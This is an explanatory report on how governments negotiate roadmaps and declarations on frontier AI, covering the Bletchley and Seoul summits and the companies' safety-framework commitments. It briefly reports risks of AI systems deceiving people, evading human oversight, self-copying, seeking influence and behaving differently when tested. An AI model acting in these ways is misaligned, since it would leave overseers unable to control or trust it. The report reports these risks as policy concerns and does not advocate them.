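# Roadmaps for longer-term international action on frontier AI: what they contain and how they are agreed

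## What a roadmap is and how governments agree on one

A roadmap for international action on frontier AI is a multi-year plan that governments have agreed on. It sets out steps in order, each with someone responsible, a date and a way to check the result. The UK government promised one in September 2023, before the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Governments have since met to discuss frontier AI at Bletchley Park (November 2023), Seoul (May 2024), Paris (February 2025) and New Delhi (February 2026). They have also made parallel plans in the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, and at the United Nations. What a summit can produce depends a good deal on the kind of text its host wants and how diplomats write it.

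### Frontier AI, and why its risks cross borders

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and those about to follow them. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, from writing software to answering questions about biology. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), 28 countries and the European Union defined frontier AI as models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", along with specialised systems that could do harm. Some writers prefer the term "advanced AI" for much the same thing, including Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, a memo on how to organise the summits.

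What counts as frontier AI changes whenever a developer builds something better, so a government that agreed in 2023 to deal with frontier AI was agreeing to deal with models that did not yet exist. The category has also broadened to cover more kinds of system. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) includes AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little human intervention), groups of agents working together, and robots built on frontier models.

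The Bletchley governments called many of AI's risks "inherently international in nature". One reason is that some developers publish a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, for anyone to download. A developer can monitor, update or withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) points out that people can copy, modify and redeploy published weights without constraint. A law in the developer's country has little effect on a copy running elsewhere. Models that stay on the developer's servers also create international risks, because a criminal in one country can rent a model hosted in a second to attack a hospital in a third.

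Rivalry is a different problem, in which each government worries that strict rules at home will help competitors abroad. If all of them act on that worry, standards fall everywhere. In a July report on a call to slow AI development, Fortune (2026) described a long-held belief that a pause would give China an advantage. Common standards would help with copying but would not be enough for rivalry, because each side also wants proof that the others are keeping to the deal.

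### Four kinds of text

Governments negotiate a declaration and then endorse it, which binds them politically but not legally. A government that breaks one can expect complaints and some loss of trust, but not a court case. In 2018 President Trump repudiated a G7 communiqué hours after agreeing to it, as BloombergQuint reported a year later, and the other six governments had no legal remedy.

The host alone writes a chair's summary, which binds nobody. Warren and Koch (2025), in *G7/8 Documents by Type, 1975–2024*, define it as an overview in which the chair may express views that some participants do not share. By their count, the G7 and G8 issued 232 negotiated communiqués and only 22 chair's summaries from 1975 to 2024.

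A company commitment is a public promise by a developer, sometimes in wording agreed with a host government. It binds only the company, and only through its reputation, unless a legislature later turns the promise into law. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. These are developers' policies on how they will assess and limit severe risks from their models. Most such risk management was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to write parts of it into law.

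A treaty is the only one of the four that creates obligations under international law. States negotiate it, and each then consents to be bound, usually by ratifying it at home. If one state breaks it, the others can demand that it comply, claim reparation, and go to an international court if the parties have accepted the court's jurisdiction. One example is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, under which states phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Velasco and colleagues attribute its success partly to its clearly defined scope. None of the four AI summits produced a treaty.

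A text is a treaty if the states meant it to create legal obligations, whatever its title, but lawyers still disagree about how to tell. According to a United Nations record of its work, the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, has debated which indicators distinguish treaties from non-binding texts and what legal effects a non-binding text may still have. By June 2026 its drafting committee had reached five provisional conclusions, which Fife (2026) presented to the full commission in *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements*. Ministries therefore check even harmless-looking declarations carefully, and their lawyers will want to remove the word "shall" because it is treaty language.

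### How a summit text is made

The host country writes the first draft. Neither the AI summits nor the G20, a group of major economies, has a permanent secretariat. *Behind the Scenes of the G20* (Perera, 2017) describes a year of working groups that the country holding the chair has to coordinate. The host also sets most of the agenda. Velasco and colleagues say this freedom gave the early summits much of their political energy but also made them inconsistent from one to the next.

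The draft then goes to the sherpas, the personal representatives of heads of government, who negotiate it line by line before the leaders arrive. For the New Delhi summit, the European Commission gave notice on 15 January that it would join talks on a text, according to a Council of the EU record, *Commission's intention to enter into discussions* (2026). On 10 February a working party of member states received a revised draft, the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026). Three days later the Council's secretariat circulated the same wording for endorsement as a non-binding instrument, under the title *Declaration to be endorsed by the Commission on behalf of the Union* (2026).

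Any bargaining that changed the substance of the New Delhi declaration was over by 10 February, nine days before leaders met. The draft from that day has placeholders for the number of countries and the signatories. Otherwise, it differs from the final version, published by the Embassy of India, Belgrade, as *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), only in small points of grammar and spelling. Fortune (2026) reported from the summit that the declaration came out late on a Saturday, a day after most people expected it. Since the wording was already fixed, the delay was presumably about who would sign. The Paris text was just as settled three days before that summit, when EU delegations received the Council of the EU's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) with a note that only the title had changed slightly.

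At other summits, governments finish negotiating closer to the deadline. Before the G20 met in Buenos Aires in 2018, Argentina cut its draft to as few as three pages, from fifteen the year before, and gave the sherpas three to four days for the last round instead of the usual two, according to Caixin Global's *G-20 Is Working on an Endangered Species* (2018). The sherpas still worked through the night. People with knowledge of the talks told Fortune (2018) that contentious issues would probably appear "only in very broad and general terms", and a warning about protectionism looked likely to be dropped.

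When governments agree a text by consensus, any of them can usually block any sentence, and the host would rather weaken a verb than lose a signature. Some of the weakening comes from qualifiers. The Bletchley Declaration uses "as appropriate" or "where appropriate" five times, including once in its central promise to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on frontier risks. The choice of verb can also weaken a text. In the New Delhi declaration, governments "take note of" seven schemes and guidance documents, which in diplomatic usage acknowledges that these exist without promising to join or follow them.

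Sometimes no wording is weak enough. The G20 sherpas of 2019 gave up on a common line on climate and, as BloombergQuint reported, wrote a separate section for the American position. A chair's summary is another way out. When the United States and China fell out over trade at the 2018 summit of APEC, a group of 21 Pacific economies, the host put out a text on its own authority, the Lowy Institute noted. (In the G7 this had been a choice and not a rescue. Koch (2017), in *Have the G7 or G8 Leaders Ever Agreed Not to Issue*, a communiqué, knew of no year in which leaders had prepared a declaration, failed to agree at the summit and fallen back on a summary.)

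Governments that agree can also go ahead without those that don't. In November 2025 the United States told the other G20 members that it would oppose anything beyond a chair's statement from the Johannesburg summit, Daily Maverick reported. The other members' negotiators kept their declaration but changed its title and rewrote the first line so that it was made on behalf of the leaders "who gather in Johannesburg", according to a later Daily Maverick report. Alternatively, all the governments can postpone the matter. The Bletchley Declaration ends, "We look forward to meeting again in 2024." Postponement keeps an item open without requiring concessions from anyone, but the next host has its own agenda and need not include the item.

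### Many signatures or firm wording

The more governments have to agree on a text, the less it can require of them. When the New Delhi declaration came out, it had the backing of 86 countries and two international organisations, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026), which found no concrete commitment in it. The Indian embassy's list has 89 names, and Vikaspedia later gave 91. The backers include the United States, China, Russia and Iran. Brookings (2026) read the American endorsement as a sign that Washington may accept voluntary cooperation while it opposes formal global structures, which suggests that the United States endorsed the declaration partly because it was loose.

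Seven months later a smaller group signed a firmer text. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) asks for mandatory testing before release, and asks UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed". Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and the European Commission behind it. The list that the Finnish president's office published includes neither the United States nor China, where most of the leading developers are based. The call has limited reach until one of them joins, because the governments behind it have few frontier models to test.

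A small group does not guarantee firm wording either. Six countries and ten companies signed the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) in November, without the United States, China, Google or Meta. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the call still had no shared limits on risk. The best argument for starting small is that others can join later on terms they had no chance to weaken. The Finnish-hosted call remains open to new signatories.

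### Six questions for any plan

Signatures, many or few, do not make a text a plan. These six questions test whether it is one:

1. What is the aim?
2. What are the steps, in order?
3. Who does each step?
4. By when?
5. What evidence or event triggers the next step?
6. Who checks?

These criteria were made for the comparisons in the following sections. No government or summit has adopted them, and a text that fails most of them can still do some good, for instance by getting rivals to agree on what the problem is.

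The fifth question is included because AI development does not follow the schedule of diplomatic negotiations. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments risk locking in ineffective measures if they act early and leaving people exposed if they wait for proof. A trigger partly addresses this dilemma, because states agree now on what they will do if a specified condition is met and act only then.

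An invented pledge, "states will cooperate on testing models", contains only part of an aim. Suppose twelve countries want to turn it into a three-year plan starting in January 2027. Each has an AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and two are home to frontier developers. Their aim is that by the end of 2029 no developer in the twelve countries will release a frontier model until institutes from two countries have tested how useful it is for cyberattacks and for making biological weapons.

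| Step | Who does it | By when | What triggers the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Write common tests and define which models count | All twelve institutes, two of them leading | September 2027 | Every institute approves the tests |
| 2. Run the tests separately on the same three public models | All twelve institutes | June 2028 | The institutes reach the same verdict on nine tests in ten |
| 3. Test one unreleased model in each developer's home country, at a secure site | The home institute and one foreign institute | March 2029 | The two institutes agree, and nothing leaks |
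| 4. Make testing by two countries a legal condition of release | The two home countries' legislatures | December 2029 | If a later model fails, all twelve governments meet within 14 days |

For the sixth question, the ten countries without a frontier developer appoint three auditors, who visit the institutes. Each January, the auditors publish a list of the steps that are done, late or missed.

The sherpa of a reluctant government, one of the two with a domestic developer, could accept the aim because it is three years off, and steps 1 and 2 because they involve only models that are already public. Naming who will carry out each step would be harder to accept. Naming an institute means paying for its staff, and step 4 commits a legislature, which no sherpa can do. Dates would be harder still, because once a deadline is missed, anyone can say that the government failed.

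The triggers take decisions away from ministers. They could also delay the country's own company while a competitor outside the twelve keeps selling. A reasonable technical objection is that all twelve institutes could reach the same wrong conclusion because a model behaved differently in their tests than it would in real use. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so dangerous abilities may go unnoticed.

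The sherpa would fight hardest over outside access and checking, because an unreleased frontier model is a trade secret and possibly a weapon. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* recounts that on 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Secretary ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its two newest models for all foreign nationals. Fortune reported that the suspension lasted several weeks. A government willing to cut off paying customers is unlikely to welcome foreign officials to a model still in development, or auditors who publish what they find.

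The governments therefore soften the text. They replace "By March 2029" with "in a timely manner", the nine-in-ten rule with "taking account of test results", and the auditors with a voluntary exchange of experience, and they defer step 4 to the next summit. This leaves very little beyond the original pledge. A host who expects this might do better to ask all twelve for only the first two steps, with their dates and published results, and look for a smaller group to try the third.

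## The roadmap promised for the Bletchley summit, 2023

On 4 September 2023, eight weeks before the first AI Safety Summit, the UK government announced what it wanted from the meeting. It had five objectives:

1. a shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI and of why governments need to act
2. a "forward process" for international collaboration, meaning arrangements that carry the work from one summit to the next
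3. measures that individual developers should take to make their models safer
4. areas for joint safety research, including ways to evaluate models and new standards
5. examples of the good that safely developed AI could do

The last sentence of the UK government's announcement listed three "practical next steps" for the summit to agree: further discussion of how developers could put safety measures into practice, an assessment of the most important areas for countries to work on together, and "a roadmap for longer-term action". The government did not say who would write the roadmap or how many years it would cover. Other countries had probably not agreed to write one, because the UK was only beginning formal talks with them that week.

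### Preparing the summit

Two representatives of Prime Minister Rishi Sunak led the preparations: Matt Clifford, co-founder of the start-up incubator Entrepreneur First, and Jonathan Black, a former senior diplomat. According to Reuters' *Britain appoints tech expert, diplomat to spearhead its AI summit* (2023), their task was to rally political leaders, AI companies and experts. Clifford, who served as Sunak's sherpa, told ChinaTalk in an interview (*Matt Clifford*) that he worked on the summit for only ten weeks before a two-week handover.

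The UK decided early to invite China, which some in Sunak's party disliked. Clifford thought talks on governing AI would not be credible without China. On a visit to Beijing, he found officials and companies readier to talk than he had expected. The list of risks presented by the Beijing Academy of AI closely matched the lists he knew from Western online forums, including AI that copies itself and AI that helps people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

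In the introduction to *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the UK government limited the agenda to two kinds of risk: misuse (such as help with a biological attack) and loss of control over advanced systems. It left misinformation, bias and mass automation to other international bodies and national policies. It also planned for only about 100 participants, and Fortune (2023) reported that civil society groups complained the organisers had shut them out.

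Hundreds of people without a seat at the summit took part in consultations beforehand, at 24 events, but these could not have served as the promised assessment. In the consultation summary, also part of the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), officials warned that the views in it were not a consensus and that participants did not have to give evidence for them. The organisers had not tried to find out whether there was a shared position. The timing was also poor, because the last of the four official events, at the Royal Society, fell on 25 October, the day by which officials hoped to finish the wording of the summit's declaration.

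That deadline comes from Milligan and Deutsch (2023), *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable*, which also described a draft of the declaration dated 16 October. The final text is a little softer, stating that developers and governments "should", rather than "must", make AI safe and trustworthy. It replaced a warning that "AI systems may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control" with "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", and changed "dangerous" capabilities to "harmful" or "significant" ones. It kept the warning of catastrophic harm.

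Milligan and Deutsch also reported that the UK wanted follow-up meetings every six months and a yearly scientific report, but they did not mention a roadmap. The UK government published the summit programme on 16 October, six weeks after promising the roadmap, as another part of its *AI Safety Summit* (2023). The programme did not mention a roadmap either, but said ministers would "agree next steps" on the second day.

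### What the governments agreed

The UK government reported the results in its own text, the *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). The table compares the September announcement with that summary and the other documents from the summit week.

| Promised on 4 September | Result |
|---|---|
| Shared understanding of the risks | The Bletchley Declaration |
| Forward process | A small virtual summit co-hosted by Korea within six months, and a full one in France after a year |
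| Measures for developers | Safety policies published by seven companies, and a UK paper on good practice |
| Joint research and standards | A scientific report, and a statement on safety testing |
| Examples of AI for good | An £80 million programme for responsible AI in Africa |
| Discussion of how to put safety measures into practice | A roundtable on 1 November |
| Assessment of the most important areas for collaboration | Three priorities for the next 12 months, from one roundtable |
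| Roadmap for longer-term action | None |

The UK government's *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023) presented the dates for Korea and France only as the forward process, though a generous reader could count them as a roadmap. In his closing speech, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) claimed four achievements: a shared understanding of the risks, the scientific report, the testing agreement and the series of summits. A week later, the government's written statement, *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (UK Parliament, 2023), accounted for all five objectives and again left out the roadmap.

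The Declaration, which the UK government published on the first day of the summit, comes closest to a plan in its two-part agenda. In the first part, governments identify the risks that concern them all and keep a shared scientific understanding of them up to date. In the second, each government makes policies for its own country to deal with those risks, "collaborating as appropriate". Policymaking is therefore mostly left to individual countries, and a country could act slowly, or barely at all, without violating the Declaration. New Zealand committed itself to little when it joined in October 2024.

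All the countries at Bletchley also backed a report on the state of the science, which became the *International AI Safety Report*. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, would chair it, and each country would nominate an expert to advise him. Sunak compared the idea to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. In a press release on 2 November, the UK government (2023) said that the report would set out priorities for further research. This was narrower than the promised assessment, because governments cannot tell from a list of research priorities which problems they most need to tackle together.

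The plan for follow-up summits did set dates. Korea held the Seoul summit roughly on time, and France held the Paris summit about three months late.

### A testing agreement without China

On the second day a smaller group went further. The participants in the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union, along with ten companies:

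- Amazon Web Services
- Anthropic
- Google
- Google DeepMind
- Inflection AI
- Meta
- Microsoft
- Mistral AI
- OpenAI
- xAI

Eighteen of the countries behind the Declaration were missing from the testing commitment's list, though three of them (Ireland, the Netherlands and Spain) belong to the EU. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who then led the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, and chaired one of the summit's roundtables, wrote in *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy* (2023) that China, Brazil, India and Indonesia had signed the commitment, but none of the four is on the list. Reuters reported that China's representatives had no part in the second day's talks, although its vice minister of science and technology met the UK Technology Secretary, Michelle Donelan, at Bletchley that day.

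The statement gives the leading role to the country where a developer is based. That country's government recognises an "increasing role" in ensuring that someone outside the company evaluates frontier models before and after release. The tests should cover dangers to national security, public safety and society. The government plans to share the results, where it can do so safely, with other countries where people will use the model. As the UK said, this was a change from leaving the testing to developers alone.

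The companies promised less than Sunak's announcement of a "landmark agreement" implied. No company promises in the statement to hand over a model. According to the chair's summary, the companies agreed to "support" independent testing of their next models, and some committed to work with the UK's new AI Safety Institute so that it could test models before release. Neither document sets terms of access or a deadline for developers to provide it. The UK made the firmest commitment, which was that its institute would have evaluations ready in time for the next generation of models, including those due out in 2024.

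### Priorities for one year and for five

The closest the summit came to the promised assessment was a roundtable on the first day about what the international community should do. Cuéllar chaired it. The summary, in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), has three priorities for collaboration over the next 12 months:

- a shared understanding of what frontier AI can do and the risks it presents
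- a coordinated approach to safety research and to evaluating models
- partnerships to share the benefits of AI in ways that narrow global inequality

These were sensible priorities, and the second is specific enough to act on. But they came from one conversation, with no published evidence, method or explanation of what the participants had considered and left out. No one took charge of them, though the participants thought "a range of multilateral fora" could take them forward.

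A session the next day had a title much closer to a roadmap, "Priorities for international attention on AI over the next 5 years to 2028". It was to cover the priorities for collaboration and "the key choices and challenges". Oliver Dowden, the Deputy Prime Minister, chaired it, and the summary, in the second-day volume of the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), has five points:

- AI offers enormous opportunities, and dealing with the risks will help to unlock them.
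- It is already useful in public services, medicine and the response to climate emergencies.
- People need to trust that others are using it ethically and responsibly.
- Governments should invest in skills, both among the public and in their own ranks.
- Academia and civil society should take part.

Few governments would ever disagree with any of this. The summary contains no ranking, gives no dates between 2023 and 2028, and does not mention frontier AI. It mentions the AI Safety Institute once, under skills, as a place where academics and businesses work side by side.

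The people in the room may well have said more. In a preview of the second day, The National (2023) described a session on five-year priorities that Sunak would lead with a small group from the US, the EU, Italy, France, Germany, Australia and the UN. Japan, South Korea and Singapore were to join by video. It's unclear whether this was the same session as Dowden's. Cuéllar attended the closed final session with Sunak and other leaders, and wrote that they discussed how to define the thresholds at which AI becomes dangerous and how to "trust but verify" that countries were keeping their promises. A roadmap would have needed to answer both questions. Published notes on a private discussion among leaders are a poor substitute for a plan, because the host has good reason to leave out anything that might embarrass a participant.

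The notes from the first day's roundtables were bolder. The roundtable on loss of control, chaired by Singapore's Josephine Teo, raised the possibility of greater restrictions on some aspects of frontier AI development, "or potentially even a pause". Donelan's roundtable on developers concluded that companies had to have better safety policies in place in months, not years. These sessions mixed ministers with researchers and company staff, who could suggest an idea without committing a government to it.

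### Eight policies left for later

In the chair's summary, the UK listed eight "more ambitious policies" that participants had discussed and would return to in later sessions:

1. Give existing voluntary commitments a legal or regulatory footing in due course, and agree common safety standards that scientists can measure.
2. In some circumstances, presume that a model is dangerous until its developer has proved it safe, and only then allow its release.
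3. Let governments test models early in training, and develop tools to forecast a model's capabilities before training begins.
4. Set standards for how often a system may fail or surprise people, measured in a way that others can reproduce.
5. Test AI in the setting where people use it, and require an infallible off-switch in critical infrastructure.
6. Weigh the particular risks of open-source models against their benefits for innovation and transparency.
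7. Reduce the risk that people will use models to interfere with elections.
8. Make sure that AI benefits the widest range of people and that they are shielded from its harms.

Only the first five entries on the list contain proposals that an official could start to draft. The sixth outlines an argument, the seventh describes a worry about the near future, and the eighth states an aspiration general enough for any declaration.

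Putting voluntary commitments on a legal footing had the most support. "Multiple participants" suggested it, and Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said publicly that voluntary commitments "will not be meaningful without more accountability". The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank whose head of AI policy attended the first day, had the impression that most people there wanted regulation. It hoped that governments would discuss specific proposals within six months. An international rule was much less likely. CSIS, a Washington think tank, quoted a policymaker familiar with the various international talks in its *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2*, who thought binding rules were unlikely any time soon.

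Proof of safety before release would have changed the most, because developers would have had to show that their models were safe, whereas a regulator that wants to stop a product normally has to show that it is dangerous. Participants suggested applying the principle either to the models already on the market or only to models that reached certain capability thresholds, each of which would work as a "gate".

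The difficulty was getting evidence that a model is safe. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience observed that model evaluations work best when testers know exactly what they are looking for, so they miss dangers that nobody has thought of. If no test can prove a model safe, a gate that requires proof stops every model, and a usable gate has to accept weaker evidence. Somebody would have had to work out how much evidence was enough. That technical work is slow and well suited to a roadmap, but the chair's summary does not assign it to anyone.

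Testing during training would give governments an earlier warning. By the time a model is ready for release, its developer has paid to train it and may be using it internally, and a thief may have copied it. But officials would need access to a company's most closely guarded work, often before the company knew what the model could do. The safety-testing statement covers only tests before and after deployment.

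Participants disagreed about open-source models. The roundtable on unpredictable advances, led by Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, noted that developers cannot withdraw an open model after release, even if it proves dangerous. China's vice minister defended open release in the opening session, according to an analyst quoted by CNAS (2023), another Washington think tank. Some Western delegates also defended it. Cuéllar wrote that most of the safety community saw serious risks in completely open models, but that open access might keep economic power from concentrating in a few companies.

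Participants had agreed to discuss all eight at the Korean and French summits, but not to decide anything there. The UK's statement is the only evidence that they had agreed to the discussion.

### Could Bletchley have agreed more?

One explanation for the missing roadmap is that a first meeting that included China could not have agreed on more. Clifford told ChinaTalk that the UK had always expected the global layer of agreement to be "thin" and the layer among Western countries to be "thick". He also thought the UK had used a brief opportunity in late 2023, when China felt well behind in AI because of export controls on chips. China's confidence recovered within months, and he doubted that by May 2024 it would have agreed even to the Declaration, though he allowed that he might be too pessimistic.

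Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre who attended the first day, took a similar view in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*. He found the Declaration and the testing agreement thin on detail, and thought the event "more a conference than a summit". But he argued that the alternative was no meeting rather than a better one, and that regular meetings would give bureaucracies deadlines to work towards.

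This explains the loose wording of the Declaration well, but not the rest. The five-year priorities, the emptiest text of the summit, came out of the second day's talks, in which China took no part, according to Reuters. The testing group consisted of what Sunak called "like-minded governments", and they too only "plan to" do most of what they announced.

Disagreement among the countries and companies that did take part is a better explanation. Martin described three camps. Some people feared that AI could end the human species, others, prominently Meta, saw mostly benefits, and his own camp, in between, saw a series of separate, manageable problems. The chair's summary also records "a range of views as to which risks should be prioritised". Governments cannot put steps in order until they agree on their purpose, and ten weeks was not long enough to reach that agreement.

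A less forgiving view is that the UK let the hard questions lapse by deferring them. The government's statement to Parliament a week after the summit does not mention the eight policies. In 2025 the UK moved away from AI safety and towards US priorities, according to Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025). The government that drew up the list of policies was out of office by the Paris summit that year, where the UK and the US both refused to sign the final statement. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* reported that several other countries from the Bletchley process also refused.

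The questions came up again later. Companies made new safety commitments at Seoul, and in autumn 2026 the governments behind the Finnish-hosted call asked for mandatory testing before release, which is close to the second of the eight policies. That request came almost three years after Bletchley and outside the summits that were supposed to address the issue.

Both explanations are partly right, but the UK could have avoided the second problem without solving the first. It could have used the chair's summary, which China could not block, to name an official to draft a paper on each of the first five policies, due before the Seoul summit. It did much the same for the scientific report, which was given a chair and an advisory panel and survived the change of government.

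### Bletchley against the six questions

Only the first of the six questions for any plan has a clear answer in the Bletchley texts. The aim was to understand the risks of frontier AI and to test new models for them. The testing statement gives no order for its steps. Governments "will plan to" develop best practices, explore staff exchanges, arrange joint research and work towards common testing methods, with shared standards to come "in due course".

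A few tasks have someone responsible and a rough date, such as the UK institute's evaluations and the next two summits. In each case, a government had volunteered for a job it could do largely by itself. The texts give no responsible party or deadline for work that needed several governments.

There are no triggers either. Cuéllar's list of technical work still to be done included "tripwires", which would subject certain models to closer scrutiny and constraints. The gates in the second deferred policy would have served the same purpose.

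The summit appointed nobody to check on progress, though CSIS understood that progress would be monitored at the Korean meeting. According to the UK government's programme for that meeting, *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), the organisers planned to ask "a limited number of participants" how they were fulfilling their Bletchley commitments, so these participants would be reporting on their own progress.

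Journalists and members of Parliament did some of the checking instead. According to a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had shared models with the UK institute before release, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not. In May 2024 a committee of MPs said it was "concerned" by such suggestions and asked the government to confirm which models the institute had tested, Computer Weekly reported. The MPs had no published schedule to hold the companies to, and because the Bletchley texts did not say which models the companies would share, or when, a company could withhold one and still maintain that it had kept its promise. The institute has since tested models extensively, including for chemical, biological and cyber risks, as Opinio Juris noted.

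## Deadlines carried from Seoul to Paris, 2024

The second summit, which South Korea and the UK hosted on 21 and 22 May 2024, left several groups with work to finish before the third summit, in Paris the following February. Companies had to publish safety frameworks, ministers hoped to have proposals on risk thresholds, and Bengio's panel of scientists was due to complete its report. The summit did not produce a roadmap either, and a government or company could accept one of these tasks without agreeing to any plan for later years.

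### Two requests for a roadmap

In *Goals for the Second AI Safety Summit*, Garfinkel, Anderljung and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation, had asked the organisers to begin "a long-term vision and roadmap for the series". They worried that the summits would fade, as many international forums do. Governments watch one another when deciding how senior a minister to send and how hard to work on the texts beforehand, so half-hearted participation spreads. A roadmap would show participants what they stood to gain by staying involved. The Bletchley Declaration had set two broad goals but explained very little about how later summits would reach them.

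They proposed a working group to study whether frontier AI needs new international institutions. They also wanted processes that would run across several summits. In their main example, frontier developers would report on their safety practices every year, and independent experts might publish comments on the reports. The organisers could steer the companies by naming the questions that the next round of policies should answer.

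Google DeepMind made a narrower request the day before the summit. In *Looking ahead to the AI Seoul Summit*, Tom Lue (2024), the company's head of governance, suggested that governments first agree a roadmap for developing and standardising tests of frontier models, and warned against national testing regimes that duplicated or contradicted one another. A developer that sells in dozens of countries has a commercial interest in facing one set of tests, but governments would benefit too, because they could compare results.

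None of the four texts from Seoul contains the word "roadmap". The deadline for companies resembles the yearly reporting that Garfinkel and colleagues wanted, but it fell only once. The governments did not set up the working group, and they left common tests to a network of institutes that did not yet exist.

### Four texts, two with a date

The Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) contains all three government texts. The fourth text is a set of company commitments.

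| Text | Who agreed to it | Main undertaking | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul Declaration, 21 May | Ten countries and the EU | Support AI safety institutes and encourage networks among them | No date |
| Seoul Statement of Intent, 21 May | The same ten and the EU | Develop an international network for the science of AI safety | No date |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 22 May | 27 countries and the EU | Identify thresholds for severe risk and develop proposals on them | Before the Paris summit |
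| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, 21 May | 16 companies | Publish a safety framework focused on severe risks | By the Paris summit |

The ten countries were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. Together with the EU, they are the same governments that backed the Bletchley testing statement. Their leaders met by video and added innovation and inclusivity to safety as goals of the summit series. They did not assign anyone a task with a deadline.

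The UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) lists useful kinds of joint work, such as sharing information about models' risks, monitoring incidents and writing tests together. But it introduces the list with "These steps may include", and describes an international network only as a "shared ambition". The governments also intended to define priorities and report progress, but did not decide how often or to whom they would report.

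The same ten countries joined the ministers' statement, along with Chile, India, Indonesia, Israel, Kenya, Mexico, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Spain, Switzerland, Türkiye, Ukraine and the United Arab Emirates. The statement names two kinds of model capability that could pose severe risks: giving meaningful help to non-state groups seeking chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or self-copying without permission.

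The ministers named the dangers but were cautious about what they would do. They "plan to collaborate" with companies, researchers and civil society to identify the thresholds, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before Paris. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* announced this as the first agreement to develop "shared risk thresholds", which is more than the ministers promised. The ministers also looked forward to the final scientific report before Paris. They planned to work together on safety testing guidelines but set no date for them.

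China joined none of the three government texts. According to the UK government, Chinese representatives attended in person and took part in the ministers' discussions on safety, including what to work on together before Paris. Brookings' *The Bletchley Park process could be a building block for global cooperation* (2024) could not establish why China stayed out, but suggested China might see the process as Western-centric. Clifford's view that China was no longer willing to sign by May 2024 is also consistent with its decision not to join.

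The Chinese company Zhipu.ai, which develops large language models, was among the 16 companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Brookings thought Beijing was probably using it as a trial balloon. In February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened, the UK added four more companies to the list, which MLex (2025) identified as Nvidia and Magic from the US and MiniMax and 01.ai from China.

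### What a company had to publish

The companies from the Bletchley testing statement all signed. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists seven newcomers beside them: Cohere, IBM, Zhipu.ai, the South Korean companies Naver and Samsung Electronics, and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute. All 16 undertook to develop frontier AI responsibly, and to demonstrate it "by publishing a safety framework focused on severe risks" by the Paris summit. The full wording is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), from an online archive of AI policy documents. It has eight clauses, under which each company promises to:

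1. Assess the risks of its frontier models across their life cycle, including before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training.
2. Set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, explain how it chose them, give examples, and monitor how close its models are.
3. Explain how it will find and apply safeguards that keep risks below the thresholds, including security for unreleased model weights.
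4. Set out what it will do if a model reaches a threshold and, in the extreme, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".
5. Keep investing in its ability to do all of this, and take account of new science and standards.
6. Adhere to the first five clauses, and assign people and resources to them.
7. Be publicly transparent about how it is carrying out these promises, unless that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit, and share more detail privately with trusted bodies such as its home government.
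8. Explain "how, if at all" outsiders take part in assessing its models' risks, its framework and whether it follows that framework.

Suppose a developer sets its threshold at a model that could guide someone with a biology degree through making a known pathogen. It has to justify this choice and describe a case that would cross the threshold. It then has to explain its defences, perhaps filters that block certain answers and tight control over who can copy the weights. The developer has promised to withhold the model if testers keep getting past the filters and it cannot fix them.

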